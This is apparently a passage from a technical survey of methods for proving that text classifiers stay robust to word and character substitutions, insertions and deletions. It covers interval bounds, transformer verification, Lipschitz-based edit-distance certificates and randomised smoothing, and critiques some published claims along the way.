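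On SNLI's sentence pairs, where the attack could change only the second sentence, random rewording came much closer to matching IBP training. A network that adds up the word vectors reached 68.5% accuracy under attack when trained with random rewording and 75.0% when trained with IBP. The sentences are short, so random copies cover more of the possible combinations. But IBP could certify only 7.7% of the pairs for the network trained with random rewording, compared with 72.7% for the one trained with IBP.

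IBP training also changed the kind of errors that remained. Of the reviews that the attack flipped, 92% had initially been classified correctly with more than 70% confidence under normal training, compared with 14% after IBP training. In one such case under normal training, changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" made the classifier label a hostile review positive. After IBP training, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas before it had often succeeded by combining many small changes.

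The LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy, as expected from its long chain of steps. To check whether IBP could certify an LSTM that must remember something, Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label depends on whether the first and last words match, and the attacker may replace every word in between with any word. IBP certified the LSTM on all 1,000 test sequences. But the LSTM trained on sequences of only three to ten words, so the test does not show that the bounds stay tight over a full review.

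Certificates are quick to compute once the network is trained this way. Certifying the CNN on 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same set. The robust training was slower than normal training, with each pass through the data taking two to four times as long.

### When only a few symbols may change

The boxes let every word change at once. That suits a test with no limit on the number of swaps, but it makes the bound much looser than necessary when the tester allows only two or three typing errors. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) replace the boxes at the input with a shape that accounts for that limit.

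Write x₀ for the embeddings of the original text, joined into one long vector, and p for the same vector after a single swap. For a limit of *k* swaps, Huang and colleagues stretch each single change to *k* times its length:

corner for p = x₀ + k (p − x₀)

A text with exactly *k* swaps at different positions is the average of the *k* corresponding corners. A text with fewer swaps is a weighted average of its corresponding corners and x₀. The shape that spans x₀ and all the corners, which they call a simplex, therefore contains every allowed text. A weighted sum takes its extreme values at the corners of such a shape, so running each corner through the first layer gives that layer's bounds. IBP then works as before for the remaining layers.

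Suppose each of 100 characters can move a number in the first layer up or down by at most 0.1. The boxes allow a total movement of 10, while the simplex for three typing errors allows only 0.3, which is the exact maximum. The simplex bound is looser when the characters have unequal effects. If one character can move the number by 0.5 and the others still by 0.1, three changes can move it by at most 0.7, but the simplex allows 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

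Huang and colleagues tested small CNNs on film-review sentences from SST and on AG News. A typing error could replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, with up to three errors per SST sentence and two per news item. In a separate test on SST, up to three words could be replaced with synonyms from a paraphrase database. The sets of altered texts are small enough to check completely, although the largest took 1,436,026 runs of the network for a single sentence. In the table, the first figure is accuracy under HotFlip, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the second is robust accuracy itself, found by checking every version.

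| Training | SST, typing errors | SST, synonyms | AG News, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Random changes | 37.8% / 13.7% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| IBP | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

On SST, the adversarially trained network is robust to typing errors on only 25.8% of the sentences. HotFlip failed to find the errors that change the network's prediction on almost half of the test set, so a tester who relied on it would wrongly conclude that adversarial training gives the best protection. Training against HotFlip had made the network much more resistant to that attack than to typing errors in general. The IBP-trained network has no such gap between its resistance to HotFlip and its resistance to typing errors in general.

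IBP training has a much smaller advantage for synonyms, where it leads adversarial training by 1.9 percentage points. No sentence in that test had more than 5,136 allowed versions, so an attack during training could cover a much larger share of them.

Certifying a text takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, whatever the limit on swaps. Huang and colleagues also found that IBP certified up to 33.2% more sentences when they switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms close together, even though the network in that comparison had only normal training. All their networks were shallow, and they expect the bounds to loosen as layers are added, which is one reason transformers need other kinds of bounds.

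### The cost on unaltered texts

Training a classifier for certified robustness makes it worse on ordinary text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives figures for IBP on two further tasks: IMDB with a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics.

| Texts | Network | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, IBP training | Source |
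|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89% | 81% | Jia and colleagues |
| SNLI | Summed word vectors | 83% | 79% | Jia and colleagues |
| SST, typing errors | CNN | 79.8% | 74.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| SST, synonyms | CNN | 84.8% | 81.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| AG News, typing errors | CNN | 89.5% | 87.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 89.1% | 77.6% | Bouri and Saoud |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 72.6% | 63.1% | Bouri and Saoud |
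| Yahoo! Answers | BiLSTM | 74.7% | 54.3% | Bouri and Saoud |

The loss ranges from about 2 to 20 percentage points. It was larger for the BiLSTM than for the CNN on both datasets where the two can be compared, which is consistent with looser bounds causing a greater loss. The network has to correctly classify every point within its intervals, including points that correspond to no text.

Clean accuracy falls partly because the network underfits the training data. Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the normally trained CNN had on new reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. A smaller α reduces clean accuracy less but also provides less robustness.

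Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on what share of texts an attacker alters. On IMDB, the normally trained CNN falls from 89% accuracy to 7.9% under the genetic attack, while the IBP-trained CNN starts at 81% and stays at or above 74.2%. If all errors are equally bad, the IBP-trained CNN is the better choice once more than about 11% of reviews are attacked, because it then prevents more errors on those reviews than it adds on the rest.

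### Bounding how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud propose a method that is meant to avoid this cost. Instead of following intervals through the network during training, they limit how steeply its output can rise or fall. A *growth bound matrix* (GBM) M contains, for each output F_i and each input coordinate x_j, a number at least as large as the slope of F_i along x_j anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If a swap moves the input coordinates by the amounts δ_j, then

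|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

This follows from the mean value theorem. The change in a smooth function between two points equals its slope at some point on the line between them, multiplied by the distance. Training then adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss, which favours networks whose output changes little when their input changes.

The inequality holds for word swaps even though the points between two words' embeddings correspond to no text. HotFlip's estimate uses only the slope at the original word, whereas a GBM uses the largest slope anywhere on the line between the two embeddings. The bound holds for steps of any size, provided that the whole line lies in the range for which M was calculated. A box-shaped range that contains both embeddings always contains the line between them. For the CNN, M comes directly from the filter weights and holds for any input. The bound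 also holds across the sharp corner in max(0, u), because the slope is limited on both sides of it.

A valid bound on the slopes is still not a certificate for a text. With two classes and final weights v_i, the tester would have to calculate

margin(x′) ≥ margin(x) − Σ_i |v_i| Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

using the largest |δ_j| that each word's substitutes allow, and check that the result is positive. The final weights matter because M stops before the last layer. Halving everything that enters that layer and doubling its weights would halve M without changing a single answer. Bouri and Saoud report that training reduced the sum of the entries from 96.50 to 45.33 for the BiLSTM, but this total alone does not show how many texts are robust.

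For the LSTM, the matrix covers too little of the network to prove robustness, because Bouri and Saoud calculate it only for the last step in each reading direction. It limits how much the final state can change in response to the last word read and the state just before it, but not how much substituting a word read early on changes that previous state. A proof would have to chain such bounds through every step, and they could widen as IBP's intervals do.

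For the CNN, the bound applies all the way from the embeddings to the last layer, but it is looser than IBP when every word may change. Each filter covers three to five neighbouring words, and the network keeps only the filter's strongest response in the text. IBP adds up the possible changes within one window, while the inequality for M adds them up over the whole text. In a 200-word review where all words have similar effects, the inequality would allow about 40 times as much change as IBP does for a five-word window.

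### Accuracy under attack reported as certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud nevertheless claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 percentage points above IBP. This figure and the IBP one are both accuracies under a particle swarm optimisation attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas a certified accuracy is a lower bound. PWWS, another attack in the same comparison, reduced the same BiLSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. If the two attacks used the same lists of substitutes, the true robust accuracy must be below 84.3%. Bouri and Saoud report no certificates for individual texts, so GBM has no reported certified accuracy to compare with the 74.2% and 63.0% that Jia and colleagues certified for their CNN and LSTM.

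GBM may still be useful as a training method. The CNN trained with it kept a clean accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB, compared with 81.7% for IBP in the same tests, and did at least as well as IBP under all three attacks. Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a classifier that uses BERT to produce its word vectors. In that classifier, the slope bound covers only the part after BERT. A single swap can change BERT's vectors for every word in the text, and M does not limit the size of those changes.

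Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their tensor T contains upper bounds on the second derivatives, and the combined inequality is

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

They describe the resulting guarantee as tighter than GBM's, but it can only be equal or looser, because the right-hand side is GBM's bound plus a term that is never negative. The previous line of their proof gives a tighter bound, because its first term uses the actual slope at the original text instead of the largest slope anywhere. Suppose there is one input, the slope at the original text is 0.2, the largest slope is 1, the curvature is at most 0.5, and a swap moves the input by 0.4. GBM then bounds the change by 0.40 and the combined inequality by 0.44, while the version with the actual slope gives 0.08 +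 0.04 = 0.12.

That tighter version would need a correct T, and the published one is incomplete. For the LSTM, the formulas for some pairs of inputs omit terms in the paper's own general formula, so the entries may be too small. For the CNN, the slope can jump when a different part of the text produces a filter's strongest response, and a second derivative does not capture this. The combined inequality still holds despite both problems, but only because its first term is sufficient on its own.

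The headline result is again an accuracy under attack. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 percentage points above GBM. But they attack only texts that the network classified correctly beforehand, while the rows for IBP and GBM are identical to those in the 2025 comparison, which drew its test texts at random. The mismatch is visible on IMDB, where the CNN's accuracy appears to be higher under PWWS (80.3%) than on unaltered reviews (79.4%). Multiplying the S-GBT figures by clean accuracy puts them on roughly the same footing as the others. These are the results under PWWS:

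| Method | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BiLSTM | Yahoo!, CNN | Yahoo!, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.9% | 67.5% | 54.9% | 47.3% |
| GBM | 76.3% | 76.8% | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| S-GBT, as reported | 80.3% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| S-GBT, share of all texts | 63.8% | 76.1% | 56.1% | 58.4% |

After this correction, S-GBT falls below GBM in all four columns, and also under the other two attacks. The correction assumes that clean accuracy on the sampled texts was close to that on the full test set. If it wasn't, the results could shift by a few points, which might reverse the small difference for the BiLSTM on IMDB but not the differences of around ten points on Yahoo! Answers. On that dataset, S-GBT also lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.3%, almost exactly as much as IBP did.

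## Extending proofs to transformers and to insertions and deletions

Interval bounds give useful certificates for small convolutional networks and LSTMs when an attacker can only swap words or letters. But many current classifiers are transformers, and typos also include missing and extra letters. In a transformer, the intervals quickly become too wide to prove anything, and they cannot represent an inserted letter at all.

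### What attention does to interval bounds

A transformer layer lets every word draw on every other word. It multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position *i* is then a weighted average of all the values:

output_i = Σ_j weight_ij v_j, where weight_ij is the softmax over *j* of q_i · k_j / √d

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the model repeats these steps over several layers.

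Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believe was the first verification method for transformers. They describe two difficulties absent from simpler networks. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because an altered word can change both the query and the key, and later both the attention weights and the values. Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so one altered word can affect the whole text after a single layer.

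Interval arithmetic also loses precision at the softmax, because it treats the weights as independent even though they must add up to 100%. In the earlier example with two scores, the first weight was between 50% and 88%, so the second was between 12% and 50%. If both words have the value 10, the weighted average is always 10, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between 6.2 and 13.8.

These losses multiply with depth. Shi and colleagues let one word's embedding move anywhere within a distance ε and looked for the largest ε at which IBP could still prove the label stays the same. On Yelp reviews, that distance averaged 0.00031 for a one-layer transformer. A second layer made it about 1,400 times smaller, and a third another 300 times smaller.

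### Bounding a product with planes

Shi and colleagues bound each number by linear functions of the altered word's embedding instead of by two constants. These functions record which numbers rise and fall together, so some of the uncertainty cancels in later steps.

For a product xy, with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, the bounds follow from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. Since (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0,

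l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

Each side describes a plane, one below the curved surface xy and one above it. Suppose altering a word shifts its embedding by *t*, which is between −1 and 1, so that one number in its query is x = 2 + t and the matching number in its key is y = 2 − t. The true product is 4 − t², which lies between 3 and 4. Intervals put x and y each between 1 and 3, and so put the product between 1 and 9. The lower plane is x + y − 1, which equals 3 for every *t*. The upper plane is 3x + y − 3 = 5 + 2t, which is at most 7. The planes therefore narrow the range from 1–9 to 3–7.

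Such bounds can be carried through a network forward or backward. A forward pass expresses each layer's values in terms of the altered words. A backward pass starts from a later value and substitutes one layer at a time until it reaches the input. This gives tighter bounds but is slow in attention layers, where every pair of positions needs its own set of coefficients. Shi and colleagues go forward through attention and backward through the rest. On small test models, this took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for a fully backward method, and gave almost the same bounds.

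Their main tests used transformers trained from scratch, with up to three layers and vectors of length 256. They removed part of the normalisation step that rescales each vector, because that part loosened the bounds. The table gives ordinary (Euclidean) distances for one altered word, averaged over ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words.

| Texts | Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
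|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With three layers on Yelp, the linear bounds certify a distance about 100 million times as large as IBP does. The last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary at each position. The certified distance falls from 48% of the distance in that column to 7% as the model grows from one layer to three, although the models are about equally hard to fool with a single word. Part of the gap may be real, since a point that isn't any word's embedding could flip the label at a shorter distance. But most of the decline with depth probably comes from the bounds.

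When two words were altered in sentences of up to 16 words, the average certified distance for three layers was 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST. These figures are distances between embeddings, not certified accuracies. To certify robustness to a list of synonyms, a tester has to check that every synonym's embedding lies within the certified distance of the original word's, and few are likely to lie within 0.072. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

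### Keeping track of shared uncertainty

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses a different shape, the *zonotope*, which writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The example is already in this form. Because 2 + t and 2 − t share the unknown *t*, their sum is exactly 4. Their product is 4 − t², and a zonotope cannot represent the squared term, so the method replaces it with a new unknown. Since t² lies between 0 and 1, the product becomes 3.5 + 0.5s, with *s* between −1 and 1, and in this small case the range of 3 to 4 is exact. In a full network, the new unknowns no longer have any link to *t*, and there are soon so many that the program has to merge some of them. The method, called DeepT, also uses the fact that the softmax weights add up to 1, according to *Are Transformers More Robust?*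 (2022).

DeepT was the first method to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long texts in which every word may change. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts where checking every version would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as the proof. This ratio implies that their texts had far fewer versions than the 10^31 of the median film review in Jia and colleagues' work.

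Researchers disagree about how tight DeepT's bounds are. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* claims certified distances that are on average 28 times as large as the previous best. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepT is much faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not verify more. The claims could both be true if the first paper compared DeepT with the faster, mixed version of that method and the second compared it with the fully backward version.

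*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds on the softmax, which improved verification on image classifiers with attention and on a transformer trained on SST-2. Huang, Wei and colleagues regard this work as complementary to their own, which concerns the products.

### Tuning the planes to the text

The inequality (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a second upper plane for the example, x + 3y − 3 = 5 − 2t, which mirrors the first, 5 + 2t, and is also at most 7. Averaging the two planes gives the constant 5, which narrows the range for the product from 3–7 to 3–5.

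Any mixture of two valid planes is also valid, and Huang, Wei and colleagues show that all these mixtures have the same average distance from the surface xy, the measure earlier work had used to choose planes. But a proof depends on the input with the smallest margin, so a program should adjust the mixture for each text to make the lower bound on that margin as high as possible. The team reports that tuned planes verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not verify.

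*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same mixtures differently. The smaller of two upper planes U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − max(0, U₁ − U₂), which contains a rectified linear unit. Well-developed methods for bounding that unit in effect replace it with α(U₁ − U₂), for some α between 0 and 1, which makes the upper bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

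Their method, BuFFeT, has a quick version and a slower one. The quick version sets each α to 0 or 1 by a rule. The slower one adjusts all the α values by gradient descent and stops once the bound on the margin is positive. In the example, the quick version could get a bound no better than 7, while the slower one could find α = 0.5, which gives the bound of 5.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models trained on SST or Yelp, with one altered word per text. On single-layer models, the quick and slower versions of their method both did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. On six-layer models, the quick version certified distances up to 1.8 times as large as the older method did, and the slower version up to 3.6 times. The quick version sometimes did worse than the older method, while the slower one did worse only once in the main comparison.

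Their six-layer models, with vectors of length 512, are the largest transformers in this group of studies to have deterministic certificates. They also certified TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers. By a rough count, the six-layer model has fewer than 10 million parameters in its layers, so the largest classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked are over a thousand times its size. Its certificates also cover changes to only one word.

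### What exact verification would require

All these methods can fail to certify a text that is robust. Exact methods avoid this. One such method, *branch and bound*, splits the range of inputs whenever the bounds are too loose and treats each part separately. If the program splits the example at t = 0 and picks the better plane for each half, the upper bound falls to 4, the true maximum. But each further split can double the number of parts, and a word's embedding has hundreds of coordinates to split. *Are Transformers More Robust?* works towards an exact method that finds the smallest perturbation that changes a transformer's answer. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues, exact methods cannot yet process models the size of BERT.

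Shi and colleagues note that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks of rectified linear units. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The result concerns the worst case over all networks, with inputs that vary continuously, so it rules out only a general method that is always both exact and fast. For one fixed classifier, whatever its architecture, and a finite perturbation set, a program can always settle the question by running the classifier on every version of the input. A particular network may also be easy to verify, as are the ones that Jia and colleagues trained for IBP.

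### Why insertions and deletions defeat boxes

The methods so far compare the original and altered texts position by position, but inserting a letter shifts every later letter and lengthens the text by one position. IBP assumes an input of fixed length, so it has no box for the extra position.

Padding the text with blanks would keep its length constant, but the boxes would still be too large. An insertion can put any letter at any position, so the box for each position must cover the whole alphabet. Together, the boxes then contain every possible text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those texts the same label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that even a single replacement causes this problem if any letter may replace any other.

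Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoided it for replacements by computing their bounds after the first layer and scaling up the effect of one change to cover several. This works because the effects of replacements at different positions add up, whereas the effects of insertions don't, since the first insertion shifts all the letters that the second one affects. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to insertions and deletions by running the first layers on every text at distance 1. That can mean 85,686 texts for one AG News item, compared with at most 722 when letters could only be replaced by those on neighbouring keys. The adapted method takes at least as long as checking each text exactly, and it covers only one edit.

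An LSTM reads text from left to right and carries a single state forward, so a proof can use one box for all the states it could be in after *i* letters of the original and *j* edits. For a 200-letter text and up to two edits, that makes about 600 boxes instead of millions of separate texts. ARC (2021) certifies LSTMs recursively in this way against user-defined edits, such as deleting stopwords or duplicating words. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) describes ARC as the only earlier technique for arbitrary kinds of edits, and notes that it works only on recursive models. The paper proposes extending this approach to decoder-only transformers, in which each word attends only to the words before it, by treating a one-layer transformer as a two-layer RNN.

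### From edit distance to a certified radius

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs no boxes. It looks for a number G such that a single edit, of any kind and at any position, changes the margin by at most G. Mathematicians call G a *Lipschitz constant*. After *k* edits, the margin is still at least margin(x) − kG, so

certified radius = margin(x) / G, rounded down

If the division leaves no remainder, the last edit could still produce a tie. When there are several wrong classes, the tester calculates the radius for each and takes the smallest.

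Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by following an edit through the network layer by layer. Because edit distance applies to letters and the inner layers produce sequences of vectors, they measure the change with the *ERP distance*, the smallest total needed to turn one sequence into another by deleting, inserting and changing vectors. Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the total, and changing one vector into another adds the distance between them. For example, deleting the first number of 1, 9, 1, 9 leaves 9, 1, 9. The ERP distance between the two sequences is 1, while comparing them position by position, with a zero at the end of the shorter one, gives 8 + 8 + 8 + 9 = 33. For one-hot vectors, with length measured by the largest entry, every operation adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the edit distance.

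Each part of the network then gets its own constant:

- For the embedding table, it is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights, with one term for each position the filter covers.
- For the rectified linear units and the step that adds up all positions, it is 1.
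- For the last layer, it is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

G is the product of the layers' constants. A text with a margin of 2.4 has a certified radius of 2 if G is 1. If the model has three layers, each with a constant of 2, G is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the radius is 0, because 2.4/8 is less than 1.

Ordinary training leads to a large G. For a network trained normally on SST-2, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how length was measured, and LipsLev could not verify any texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Penalising a large G in the loss worked less well, because it produced either networks that could not be verified or networks that gave almost every text the same label.

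### A gap in the proof for insertions

The constant for the convolutional layer is correct for replacements. A replaced letter falls under each of the filter's weights once, in a different window each time, so the changes add up to at most the sum of the weights. This argument does not cover insertions, which also change which of the old letters fall into the same window.

A small example contradicts the published formula. Suppose a filter covers ten letters and subtracts the last from the first, so its weights are 1, eight zeros and −1. The letter "a" has the embedding 1, "b" has the embedding 0, and the final weights differ by 1. The constants are then 2 for the filter and 1 for everything else, so under the formula a single edit should change the margin by at most 2.

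In the text "ababab…", letters nine places apart always differ, so every window that starts with "a" contributes 1 and every other window contributes 0. Nine windows span the gap after an "a" in the middle of a long text, and five of them start with "a", for a total of 5. After a letter is inserted into this gap, the windows with the new letter strictly inside them start and end with letters that used to be eight places apart. Those letters are equal, so these windows contribute 0. The two windows with the new letter at one end together contribute 1. The total has fallen by 4, twice what the formula allows.

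For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying the constant by the filter width is a safe repair. An insertion replaces the windows that span the gap with new ones, one for each position in the filter, and each new window changes the total by at most the old constant. For a filter of width 10, this repair would reduce every radius to a tenth, though a more careful argument would probably give a smaller factor. LipsLev's published radii are therefore proven for replacements, but not yet for insertions and deletions.

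### Verified accuracy on four collections

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer that read single characters. They tested the networks on 1,000 texts per collection, except for Fake-News, a collection of long news articles, where they used only 50 because the slower methods took too long. For each collection, the table uses the measure of length that gave LipsLev its best result at one edit. Robust accuracy comes from checking every text at distance 1, and the attack is Charmer, a character-level method.

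| Texts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, one edit | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | Under attack, two edits | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

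At one edit, LipsLev's certified accuracy never exceeds the robust accuracy, so the totals show no sign of false certificates. Some could still exist, because nobody has compared the results text by text. At two edits, an exhaustive check took too long, so the certified accuracy can only be compared with the results of the attack.

LipsLev's great advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds per AG News item, compared with 29 seconds for checking every text at distance 1 and 32 seconds for IBP. Longer texts were easier to verify, perhaps because one letter matters less in them. The AG News items that LipsLev verified averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228.

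Clean accuracy falls considerably. The AG News network labels 74.80% of unaltered items correctly, compared with 89.5% for the normally trained character network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. In a separate comparison on SST-2 validation texts, keeping G at 1 lowered clean accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%. Adding layers lowered both clean and verified accuracy.

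### Why the method stops at convolutional networks

LipsLev cannot simply multiply in a Lipschitz constant for attention, because attention has none. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant of a transformer has no upper limit. An example with three words shows why. Their embeddings are the single numbers t, c and −c, and each word's query, key and value equal its embedding. At t = 0, the first word gives all three words equal weight and its output is 0. A slight increase in t shifts weight from −c to c, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2c²)/3. That rate is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every c.

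A real classifier has a finite vocabulary, which limits how large its embeddings can be. A constant therefore exists for texts up to a fixed length, but it may be far too large to certify anything. In image recognition, researchers have changed the attention formula to keep the constant finite, or calculated it only near a particular input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider both approaches difficult to adapt to edit distance.

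Tokenisation is a further obstacle. Most transformers read pieces of words, and one wrong letter can replace a single token with three, as happened with "bosfon". A proof covering edits to letters would therefore also need a bound on how many token edits each one can cause. Models that read single characters avoid this problem, but transformers tend to perform poorly on such input. Certificates based on randomly deleting tokens work with any classifier, including a transformer, but they apply to a vote over many altered copies of the text and hold only with a stated probability.

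## Proving robustness by voting over randomly altered copies

The proofs so far follow numbers through a network, so each one depends on the network's architecture and weakens with its depth. *Randomised smoothing* avoids both problems by building a new classifier around an existing one, called the *base classifier*. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The certificate covers only this vote, not the base classifier used by itself.

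The proof relies on comparing the copies, not on analyzing the network's calculations. Suppose the program makes the same random choices for a text and an attacked version of it, and the resulting copies are identical 95% of the time. Any base classifier gives identical copies the same label, so the share of votes for any class can differ by at most five percentage points between the two texts. If the correct class gets 80% of the votes on the original, it gets at least 75% on the attacked version and still wins.

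The method needs only the model's labels, so it works with a transformer of any size or a model that outsiders can only query. However, every answer takes many runs of the model, and the base classifier has to classify the altered copies accurately. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) say in *RS-Del* that smoothing generally performs poorly with a conventionally trained classifier, so they train theirs on randomly altered copies.

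### Random synonyms and random masks

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies the idea to word substitutions. The method randomly replaces words with others from synonym-based lists, then averages the classifier's outputs over the altered copies to determine whether it can certify the text. The base classifier can be BERT, with only the top layer trained on altered sentences.

An attacker who changes "good" to "fine" barely affects the copies if the two words have nearly the same list of replacements. Suppose each word has ten equally likely replacements and the lists share eight. The program can pair its random choices so that both texts get the same word 80% of the time. With three such swaps, the copies agree only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so a useful certificate needs lists that overlap almost completely. *Text-CRS* (2023), which randomises embeddings, calls equal probabilities unrealistic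 because some synonyms are closer to the original word than others.

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, does not need word lists. It hides a fixed share of the words behind a mask symbol, and if it happens to hide all the changed words, the copies are identical whatever the attacker wrote there. When *s* of *n* words stay visible, the probability of hiding all *r* changed words is

C(n − r, s) / C(n, s)

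where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* words out of *n*. For a 200-word text with 20 visible words and six changed ones, this is 53%.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out that inserting a single word voids this kind of certificate. Masking a word doesn't change the number of words in a text, so a masked copy of a 201-word text can never match a masked copy of a 200-word text.

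### The certificate for random deletion

RS-Del deletes words instead of hiding them. It removes each word independently with probability *p* and leaves no gaps between the remaining words. RS-Del was designed to detect malicious software, where the words are the bytes of a program file and there are two classes. CERT-ED applies the method to text and extends the proof to any number of classes.

Suppose that the correct class gets a share *m* of the votes on the original text and that an attacker replaces *r* words. If the program makes the same random choices for both texts, all *r* changed words disappear with probability p^r, and the two copies look alike. In the remaining 1 − p^r of cases, at least one changed word survives. The base classifier could do anything with those copies, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that all of them voted for the correct class before the attack and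 none do afterwards. The correct class's share on the attacked text is therefore at least

m − (1 − p^r) = m − 1 + p^r

With m = 0.98 and p = 0.9, the guarantee shrinks as follows:

| Replaced words *r* | p^r | Guaranteed vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.570 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.511 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.458 |

With two classes, the correct one wins as long as its share is above one half, so the certified radius is 6.

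With more classes, the tester also has to limit the runner-up. By the same reasoning, its share m′ can rise by at most 1 − p^r. The correct class stays ahead if m − 1 + p^r is greater than m′ + 1 − p^r, and solving for *r* gives the formula in CERT-ED:

certified radius = log_p((2 + m′ − m)/2), rounded down

For two classes with m = 0.98 and m′ = 0.02, the fraction is 0.52 and its logarithm to base 0.9 is 6.2, which again gives a radius of 6. The two-class formula in RS-Del also gives 0.52.

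RS-Del also lets the tester move the threshold away from one half, which is useful when attackers want to cause only one kind of error. Suppose a spam filter deletes 90% of the words and marks an email as spam when at least 30% of the copies vote for spam. A spam email with 98% of the votes for spam then has a radius of 10 instead of 6, because its share only has to stay above 30%. A legitimate email with 98% of the votes for legitimate has a radius of only 3. The exchange may be worthwhile, because few people have a reason to alter a legitimate email to get it blocked.

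### Why substitutions are the worst edits

A program that only deletes words can also protect against inserted ones. If an attacker inserts *r* words, all of them disappear with probability p^r. When they do, the remaining text is an ordinary random copy of the original, which gets a correct vote with probability *m*. The correct class therefore keeps at least p^r m of the votes. For six insertions in the example, this is 0.521, slightly more than the 0.511 for six substitutions.

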